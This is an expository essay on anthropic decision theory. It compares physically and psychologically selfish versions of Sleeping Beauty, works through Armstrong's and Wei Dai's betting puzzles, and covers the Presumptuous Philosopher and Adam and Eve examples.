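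| World | Chance | Total altruist | Average altruist | Physically selfish | Psychologically selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, only Sleeping Beauty exists | 1/4 | −x | −x | −x | −x |
| Heads, only Snow White exists | 1/4 | −x | −x | 0 | −x |
| Tails, both exist | 1/2 | 2 − 2x | 1 − x | 1 − x | 1 − x |
| Expected value | | 1 − 3x/2 | ½ − x | ½ − 3x/4 | ½ − x |
| Break-even price | | £2/3 | £1/2 | £2/3 | £1/2 |

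The psychologically selfish Beauty's column is the same as the average altruist's, so the 2011 argument works for her. The physically selfish Beauty's expected value is always half the total altruist's, so the same choice is best for both.

The two selfish Beauties agree on the coin's probabilities, and neither would give her copy any money, but they decide differently at a price of £0.60. The physically selfish Beauty expects ¼(−0.60) + ¼ · 0 + ½(0.40), a gain of £0.05, so she buys. The psychologically selfish Beauty expects ½(−0.60) + ½(0.40), a loss of £0.10, so she refuses.

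The total altruist would expect to gain £0.10. The difference between £0.10 and £0.05 doesn't change what a Beauty with only one of these motives would do, but it matters if she has several. A Beauty who is half psychologically selfish and half a total altruist breaks even at £0.60, while one who is half psychologically selfish and half physically selfish breaks even at about £0.57.

### Who exists on heads?

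The two chances of 1/4 are not part of the incubator story, where the coin determines only how many Beauties there will be. A second coin could provide those chances by determining which of the two the machine makes on heads. But if the machine always makes Sleeping Beauty first and adds Snow White only on tails, a planner acting for Sleeping Beauty alone would value buying at ½(−x) + ½(1 − x) and would pay up to £1/2. A planner acting for Snow White alone would value it at ½(1 − x), since Snow White never exists on heads, and would pay up to £1.

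Averaging the two values gives ½ − 3x/4, so the price is again £2/3. However, this assumes that a Beauty who doesn't know her own name gives the two planners equal weight. That seems reasonable, but it is the kind of judgement ADT was supposed to avoid, because it concerns who she might be and is made as if she did not yet know whether she would exist.

Armstrong raises a related doubt in a footnote to the 2017 paper. The philosopher John Rawls asked people to choose principles of justice from behind a "veil of ignorance", as if they did not know their own place in society. Armstrong finds it unclear whether the veil can extend to not knowing whether one exists. If Sleeping Beauty doesn't accept this extension, she can rule out the world that contains only Snow White, and the remaining chances become 1/3 for heads and 2/3 for tails. The physically selfish Beauty's price stays the same, because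 that world contributed nothing to her sum. The psychologically selfish Beauty's price would rise to £2/3. To keep it at £1/2, she must treat the lone Snow White as equivalent to herself, which leaves no world without her to rule out.

The table doesn't fit the standard version well. Beauty wakes on Monday whether the coin lands heads or tails, so there is no heads world with only Tuesday's Beauty in it, although the experimenters could create one by choosing the day of the single awakening at random. The labels cause more trouble, because both awakenings happen to one body, and a Beauty who cared about whatever was physically continuous with her would care about both days. She would add up her winnings, so she would pay up to £2/3, and at a price of £0.60 she would expect to gain £0.10, not £0.05.

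For Beauty to ignore the other day, Armstrong has to assume that she doesn't value a day she won't remember, or a day on which she won't remember the current one. In 2011 he suggested a hedonist with a high discount rate, who cares very little about later pleasures. Such a person could exist, but people who are selfish in the ordinary sense care more about their own future than she does.

### Is either meaning correct?

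The psychologically selfish Beauty's attitude needs some defence, because she is selfish towards Snow White on tails but treats Snow White's money as her own on heads. Armstrong appealed to Robert Nozick's "closest continuer" theory, on which a person's later self is whoever most closely continues her, provided nobody else does so equally well. We all change from moment to moment and still care about the person we turn into. On this view, someone who does not exist might similarly value whoever is most like her.

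One reader wondered why resemblance should matter only then. If Sleeping Beauty values Snow White for being like her, she seems to have the same reason on tails, when Snow White is in the next room. The theory also gives less support than Armstrong needs. It traces a person from an earlier self to a later one, but in the incubator there is no earlier self, so a Snow White who exists alone is not a continuation of anyone. The theory fits better if an earlier Beauty goes to sleep and the machine makes copies of her, but then she has some reason to care about both copies.

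Playing devil's advocate against the gnome argument, Beluga offered another defence of £1/2. He described an egoist who refuses to identify with the person who would have been in the same cell had the coin fallen the other way. They share no past, and the egoist considers that person no more "me" than the one next door. He can't win money from the neighbour and doesn't mind whether the neighbour exists, so he bets like an average altruist. But lackofcheese pointed out that an egoist who doesn't know how the coin fell must still decide how much weight to give each person he might turn out to be. Refusing to identify with any of them doesn't determine those weights, and the bet depends on them.

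Physical selfishness has awkward consequences too. Armstrong imagines a teleporter that scans a traveller, builds a copy at the destination and destroys the original. A psychologically selfish traveller would use it willingly, but a physically selfish one may refuse. If she values only the individual she is at this moment, she could jump off a cliff without concern, because she would regard the person who hit the ground as someone else. Most people who say they care only about themselves mean something between these extremes. Armstrong grants that even a selfish agent must value a sufficiently close future self, since otherwise she could hardly be said to make decisions.

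Despite these difficulties, one of the two meanings could still be more natural than the other. Another reader of the 2014 post imagined two early humans who agree that sparrows, crows and pigeons are birds, and then meet a penguin. They may argue about whether it is a bird, but the question could still have a best answer. Similarly, Armstrong's argument establishes only that both meanings are consistent with ordinary selfishness.

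The reader's point is sound, but we still need something to settle the matter, as anatomy and ancestry do for penguins. In the incubator, physical selfishness seems closer to ordinary usage, because a selfish person doesn't normally mind someone else's loss in a world she was never part of. In the teleporter, many people would lean the other way. Armstrong looked to stability for a test, and neither kind of selfishness does well on it. An agent who expects the machine to duplicate her would want her duplicates to help each other, since she cares about her future and both are part of it. If she could rewrite their preferences in advance, she would make them less selfish. His 2017 paper therefore calls selfishness an unstable concept.

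### A mixture of altruism and hostility

Armstrong had another reason for favouring £1/2. He sometimes modelled a selfish Beauty as an equal mixture of a total altruist and a character called Sleeping Anti-Beauty. On tails, the altruist adds her copy's gain to her own, while Anti-Beauty subtracts it. Averaging the two leaves only her own gain, which is all a selfish person cares about.

On heads there is nobody to oppose, so Anti-Beauty loses x. On tails the two gains cancel. Her expected value is therefore −x/2, so she won't pay anything for the coupon. The total altruist's expected value is 1 − 3x/2, and the average of the two is ½ − x, the halfer-like result.

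Beluga objected that hostility is not the mirror image of total altruism. A total altruist cares about everyone's money, including in worlds where she doesn't exist. Hostility to "the other one" is indexical, so we have to say what a hostile Sleeping Beauty wants in a world that contains only Snow White. If she is indifferent there, the mixture gives half weight to Snow White's loss, and the price is £4/7. If she is glad of the loss, her gladness cancels the altruist's concern and the price is £2/3, but then the hostile Beauty is indifferent to the coupon at every price instead of refusing it. The price is £1/2 only if she minds Snow White's loss as much as her own.

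Beluga concluded that three claims can never all be true: that a total altruist pays up to £2/3, that a hostile Beauty pays nothing, and that selfishness is a mixture of the two. This is right if selfishness is physical, but the claims are compatible if it is psychological, and the 2017 paper mentions the mixture only in connection with psychological selfishness. We cannot use the mixture to decide which kind of selfishness to prefer, because we must already have chosen one to define the hostile Beauty.

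### The selfish philosopher

The same choice affects the Presumptuous Philosopher. In Armstrong's version, the larger universe has a trillion trillion times as many observers as the smaller one, and a trillion trillion philosophers instead of one. Only the number of philosophers affects the odds. If each universe had one philosopher, SIA would give even odds, because he would be a trillion trillion times more likely to exist in the larger universe but less likely, by the same factor, to be its philosopher.

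Armstrong says that a selfish philosopher will bet at even odds. The other philosophers' bets are linked to his, but he doesn't care what they win, so in a large universe he counts only his own prize. The 2017 paper keeps this claim, although its table supports it only for psychological selfishness. The calculation that gives even odds counts the full loss from a bet in the small universe, even though the philosopher may not exist there.

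Suppose that there are N philosophers in the large universe, and that each is equally likely to be the one who would exist in the small universe. A physically selfish philosopher considers a ticket that costs £x and pays £1 if the universe is large. Its value to him is

½ · (1/N)(−x) + ½(1 − x),

which is zero when x = N/(N + 1). With two philosophers this is Beauty's £2/3. With a trillion trillion, he will bet on the large universe at a trillion trillion to one, the same odds as a total altruist.

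A reader of Armstrong's paper used an imaginary button to expose the hidden assumption. The button does nothing in the small universe, but in the large one it kills everyone who would not have existed had the universe been small. A philosopher who was sure of existing in both universes could press it safely, but no philosopher can know that he would survive.

Armstrong also suggests that people find the philosopher absurd, but don't mind a Beauty who bets like a thirder, because they tacitly imagine him as selfish and her as devoted to a cause or to her copies. This explanation works only if they imagine him as psychologically selfish. A physically selfish philosopher makes the notorious bet on the large universe even though he thinks the two universes equally likely, because if the universe is small, the person who loses the money is almost certainly someone else.

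## Selfish preferences when Beauty learns which copy she is

On tails, both Beauties pay the same price for the coupon and win the same prize, so a selfish Beauty can decide what to pay without knowing which of them she is. In 2011 Wei Dai asked about a bet that treats the two rooms differently. His question poses a difficulty for psychological selfishness, and it raises the wider question of whether an agent who cares about "me" can keep the same preferences as she learns more.

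### A ticket for Room 1

In the incubator version, if the coin falls heads, Beauty is always created in Room 1. Suppose the experimenters tell the Beauty in Room 1 where she is and offer her a ticket that pays £1 if the coin fell heads. How much should she pay for it?

In the comments on his 2011 post, Armstrong worked out two prices for the Beauty he later called psychologically selfish. Before she knows her room, she can consider committing herself to buy at £x if she turns out to be in Room 1. On heads she is certain to be there, and gains 1 − x. On tails there is an even chance that she is in Room 2 and pays nothing, so she expects to lose x/2. The commitment is worth

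½(1 − x) + ½(−x/2) = ½ − 3x/4,

and she will agree to any price up to £2/3. Once she learns that she is in Room 1, she would bear the whole of the tails loss herself. The ticket is then worth ½(1 − x) + ½(−x), or ½ − x, and her price drops to £1/2.

Both calculations use even odds for the coin, because somebody is in Room 1 whichever way it lands. Armstrong argues that learning she is in Room 1 changes Beauty's utility as well as her information. Before, she valued a tails world by the average of what the two rooms received, and now she counts only Room 1. A total altruist still pays up to £1/2 for the ticket after the news, and an average altruist still pays up to £2/3, because neither gives extra weight to her own welfare.

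Armstrong accepted that a Beauty who abandons her commitment may be exploitable. The following trades, invented for illustration, lose her money whatever happens. She makes the first two before she knows which room she is in.

| Trade | Result in Room 1 | Result in Room 2 |
|---|---|---|
| She agrees to buy the ticket for £2/3 if she is in Room 1 | −2/3 | 0 |
| She pays £1/16 for a side bet that returns £1/12 in Room 1 | +1/48 | −1/16 |
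| On learning that she is in Room 1, she sells the ticket back for £1/2 | +1/2 | 0 |
| Total | −7/48 | −1/16 |

The side bet spreads the loss to Room 2. She considers the bet fair because she is certain to be in Room 1 on heads and has a 1/2 chance of being there on tails, so her overall probability of being in Room 1 is 3/4, and 3/4 of £1/12 is £1/16. Every trade is at her break-even price, so a tiny discount would make her want to accept all three.

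These are the prices of a double halfer, whose credence in heads stays at 1/2 throughout. An ordinary halfer raises her credence in heads to 2/3 when she learns she is in Room 1, so she would keep the ticket. The selfish Beauty could also avoid the loss by treating her room as evidence about the coin, but ADT was supposed to make that unnecessary. Otherwise she has to stick to her commitment, which is possible only if she had a chance to make one.

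A physically selfish Beauty has neither problem. Suppose again that on heads the machine is equally likely to make Sleeping Beauty or Snow White, and that on tails each is equally likely to get either room. There is a chance of 1/4 that the coin fell heads and Sleeping Beauty is in Room 1, and a chance of 1/4 that it fell tails and she is in Room 1. In every other case she has no stake in the ticket. Its value to her beforehand is

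¼(1 − x) + ¼(−x) = ¼ − x/2,

so she will pay up to £1/2. When she learns that she is in Room 1, the two cases that mattered are still equally likely, and she still pays up to £1/2. She cared about one individual all along and has merely found out where that individual is.

### Learning a name

In the 2014 discussion, lackofcheese described a similar reversal involving names. The example uses the coupon that pays on tails and a Beauty who values only her own happiness, averaged within each world over everyone who, for all she knows, could be her. Before she learns her name, she pays up to £1/2. If she then learns that she is Sleeping Beauty, she rules out the world containing only Snow White. The remaining heads world had a probability of 1/4 and the tails world 1/2, so buying the coupon for £x is worth ¼(−x) + ½(1 − x), and she pays up to £2/3. The calculation is the same if she learns that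 she is Snow White.

She therefore knows beforehand that she will value the coupon at £2/3, whichever name she hears. A trader who bought one from her for £1/2 and then sold it back for £2/3 would make £1/6 in every world, without any side bet.

If Beauty commits herself to a price of £1/2, she has to refuse a coupon at £0.55 that she wishes she could buy, whether she turns out to be Sleeping Beauty or Snow White. A costly commitment would usually have benefited the person who keeps it in some other outcome. For example, an agent who hands over $100 after heads would have received $10,000 after tails. Beauty's commitment has no such benefit, which suggested to lackofcheese that there was something wrong with the averaging itself.

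Armstrong replied that the preference mixes two incompatible rules. Before Beauty learns her name, she counts a loss on heads in full, whoever bears it, but afterwards she ignores the loss if it falls on the other person. If she had given each possible person half weight from the start, she would have been physically selfish and would have paid up to £2/3 throughout. lackofcheese pointed out that SSA also ignores worlds in which the reasoner doesn't exist. Armstrong accepted that if the mixture is incoherent, so is SSA.

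His reply works for this case. A Beauty who is psychologically selfish throughout still counts the lone Snow White's loss after learning that she is Sleeping Beauty, so her price stays at £1/2. She has to give weight to a world she knows is not the actual one, but so does everyone who follows UDT. The reply doesn't deal with the Room 1 ticket. If the news changes whose money she counts, that doesn't matter for the coupon, which brings both Beauties the same amount on tails, but it does matter for the ticket, which costs money only in Room 1.

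### Whom to average over

In Dai's next example, which involves no copying, an experimenter takes 100 people off the street and tosses a coin. The experimenter tells 99 of them how it landed and tells the other one the opposite. Intuitively, a selfish person who hears "heads" would pay up to $0.99 for a ticket worth $1 if the coin did land heads, but Dai argued that Armstrong's treatment of selfishness gives a limit of $0.50.

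Armstrong couldn't see why. If everyone who hears "heads" buys, one person loses x on tails and 99 people gain 1 − x on heads. Averaged over all 100, the policy is worth

½ · (1/100)(−x) + ½ · (99/100)(1 − x),

which is positive at any price below $0.99. Dai answered that Armstrong had not averaged over everyone in the Room 1 case. There, the informed Beauty counted only people who might still be her. The people who might be you, in the new case, are those who heard "heads". On tails that is one person, who loses x, and on heads it is 99 people, who gain an average of 1 − x, so the price is $0.50.

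| Average taken over | Room 1 ticket, after the news | Ticket for the 100 people |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the world | £2/3 | $0.99 |
| Those who have heard the same news | £1/2 | $0.50 |

Armstrong had priced one ticket at £1/2 and the other at $0.99, and neither way of averaging produces both prices. Dai thought the narrower average would be disastrous in general, because an agent who used it would change her bets only when evidence ruled out a world altogether. In an infinite universe, where everything possible happens somewhere, no evidence would ever do that.

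In a game that Manfred had proposed in the same comments, the better answer depends on which group is averaged over. A coordinator tosses a coin and picks "deciders" from ten people, one if it lands heads and nine if it lands tails. If the deciders say yes, a lone decider gets $100, but nine deciders get $1,000 each. If they say no, every decider gets $700. Averaged over all ten people, yes is worth $455 and no is worth $350. Averaged over the deciders alone, yes is worth $550 and no is worth $700. The wider average leads to the better choice here, because anyone who learns that she is a decider has excellent evidence for tails and should expect $910 from saying yes.

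Armstrong provisionally answered Dai that someone who averages only over people who heard "heads" must also account for how much more likely it is to hear "heads" when the coin landed heads. The public exchange ends with the two agreeing to continue in a private chat.

Following up Armstrong's suggestion seems to favour physical selfishness. Any particular person among the 100 has a 99/100 chance of hearing "heads" if the coin lands heads and a 1/100 chance if it lands tails, so the price is $0.99. Sleeping Beauty has a 1/2 chance of being in Room 1 on heads, since she may not exist, and a 1/2 chance on tails, so the price is £1/2. These are the two answers Armstrong wanted. A psychologically selfish Beauty who made the same allowance would count herself as certain to be in Room 1 on heads, and would pay £2/3 for the ticket even after the news.

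### Three designs for a selfish agent

UDT cannot represent the change in Beauty's preferences because it chooses a policy before any observation, which requires a single ranking of whole histories. "Money for me" ranks histories differently depending on which room Beauty is in, and until she observes something that distinguishes the rooms, nothing determines which ranking to use.

In *Where do selfish values come from?*, Dai considered three ways to build a selfish agent:

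- Its utility could depend only on what it perceives, so that it seeks pleasant experiences and has no direct concern for anything else.
- It could have fixed preferences about the whole world that contain a detailed description of the agent itself, put there when it was made.
- It could begin by caring about everyone and, with each observation, stop caring about anyone who has not observed the same thing.

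Of these agents, UDT can directly handle only the one with fixed preferences. Dai doubted that people are like that, since nobody is born with a detailed description of herself in her brain. One reader suggested that a pointer would be enough, just as a computer can locate data by its position in a file without storing a description of it. The pointer still works if someone moves the whole computer. This is a plausible account of ordinary selfishness, but two exact copies contain the same pointer, and it refers to a different person in each. A description that fit only Sleeping Beauty would have to mention something that distinguishes her from Snow White.

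The agent whose concern narrows with each observation behaves much like Armstrong's Beauty. While she doesn't know her room, she cares about both Beauties on tails, and when she hears "Room 1" she stops caring about the Beauty in Room 2. Dai noted that such an agent is not reflectively consistent, meaning that on reflection it would want to change how it makes decisions. The same is true of the agent that cares only about its perceptions. Both refuse to hand over the $100 after heads, though beforehand both would have wanted to be agents that pay.

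Dai gave a simpler example in the comments. An egoist is about to be copied, and one of the two resulting people will choose between 1 unit of pleasure for herself and 2 units for the other. If the egoist thinks she is equally likely to become either person, she expects ½ a unit from the selfish choice and 1 unit from the generous one, so she hopes the chooser will be generous. But the chooser is also an egoist and takes the 1 unit. Linked decisions don't help, because only one of the two has a choice to make and she knows who she is. The original egoist would do better to make herself less selfish before the copying.

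### Freezing or rewinding selfish values

This is the instability Armstrong saw in selfishness. It gives an egoist a reason to make her future copies care about each other, but no reason to care about strangers or about a copy who already exists. If she doesn't care about her future at all, she has no reason to change anything.

Dai saw a choice, which this argument doesn't settle, between keeping one's current values and returning to earlier ones. A machine whose concern had narrowed with experience would judge by its present values and so keep them. A person might instead decide that letting observations change her values had been a mistake, and return to her earlier ones. For the Beauty in Room 1, keeping her current values would mean caring only about Room 1 from then on, and returning to those she held just before she learned her room would mean caring about both rooms again. Someone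 who returned to her values from before her first observation would no longer be selfish. Dai also mentioned that people might keep their inconsistent way of deciding because they value it for its own sake.

Rewinding is harder to justify than freezing because Beauty has no reason to do it given her present values. Once she cares only about Room 1, she gains nothing by caring about Room 2 as well. To call the change in her values a mistake, she would need a standard other than her current values, and Dai did not claim to have one.

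Dai was no closer to an answer in 2023. The first unsolved problem listed in his *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* is that indexical values are not reflectively consistent. Someone replied that it always makes sense to commit in advance to caring about one's copies, so a person who doesn't is irrational, like someone who plans to save next month and then spends the money when the month comes. In both cases, they argued, different versions of a person disagree, and a rational agent should be able to negotiate a settlement. Dai was unpersuaded and still called most of the problems on his list "wide open".

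The comparison fits the egoist who is about to be copied, since she exists beforehand and can make the commitment. It fits the incubator's Beauties less well, because they have no common past and the one in Room 1 may learn where she is before she has thought about commitments.

### Adam, Eve and commitments made in ignorance

In 2011 Armstrong examined the effect of such commitments using Bostrom's story of Adam and Eve. The first two humans don't know whether they will have descendants, but if they do, they will have about 10²⁴. Under SSA, being among the first two of so many people would be extremely unlikely, so Adam and Eve should be almost sure that they will remain childless.

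Suppose the two histories are otherwise equally likely, and Adam can exchange a coupon that pays £1 if he has no descendants for one that pays £1 if he does. If he is selfish and has always known who he is, he values the coupons equally. But suppose he first went through what Armstrong calls a "rational baby stage", when he could reason but didn't know which human he was. At that stage, he was certain to be one of the first two humans in the short history, but had only a 2 in 2 + 10²⁴ chance of being one of them in the long history. A pound for one of the first two was therefore worth about 5 × 10²³ times as much to him in the short history as in the long one, and he would have committed himself to trading at that rate.

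If he keeps the commitment after learning that he is Adam, he will bet as though he were almost certain to have no descendants. Armstrong found this much less paradoxical than the original argument, because the bet only reflects his earlier uncertainty. The Room 1 ticket is the same problem with smaller numbers. There is one person on heads and two on tails, so a Beauty who commits before learning which copy she is bets as though heads were twice as likely as tails, while one who makes no such commitment bets at even odds.

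Armstrong also considered an Adam who always knew who he was but still bets at the long odds. He would do so because people who all accept the terms they would have chosen in ignorance can trade without threats or haggling. This is a reason to have some agreed rule, but it may not give a selfish Adam a reason to accept this one, since he knows who he is and never agreed to it. Armstrong was unsure too. He thought an agent should keep its earlier commitments if someone could profit from its inconsistency, but found this less obvious if nobody could.

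Armstrong observed that average altruists bet at the long odds in every version of the story, and attributed the variation to selfishness. The variation comes specifically from psychological selfishness. A physically selfish Adam who doesn't yet know his name must allow for the possibility that he will never exist. If every possible person is equally likely to be one of the first two in either history, his chance of being one of them is 2/(2 + 10²⁴) in each. He therefore values the coupons equally as a baby, and still does after he learns his name.

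### The value of not existing

A physically selfish agent must assign some value to worlds in which she doesn't exist. Armstrong used zero, but any other number would lead to the same decision about the coupon. If Sleeping Beauty assigns a value of C to the world with only Snow White, that world adds C/4 to her expected value whether she buys the coupon or refuses it.

As lackofcheese pointed out and Armstrong agreed, this changes if her decision can affect whether she exists. Suppose the machine predicts what its Beauties will do. If it predicts that they would each pay a fee of £p, it makes both however the coin falls. Otherwise it makes one on heads and two on tails, as usual. Let V be the value Sleeping Beauty places on existing without any winnings. A policy of paying is worth V − p to her and a policy of refusing is worth ¾V + ¼C, so she should be willing to pay up to ¼(V − C).

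If she values existing at £1 more than not existing, she will pay up to £0.25. But the coupon table lists a payoff of zero both for a Beauty who never exists and for one who exists and refuses to buy. If she takes those zeros literally, she is indifferent between never existing and existing without winnings, and she won't pay anything.
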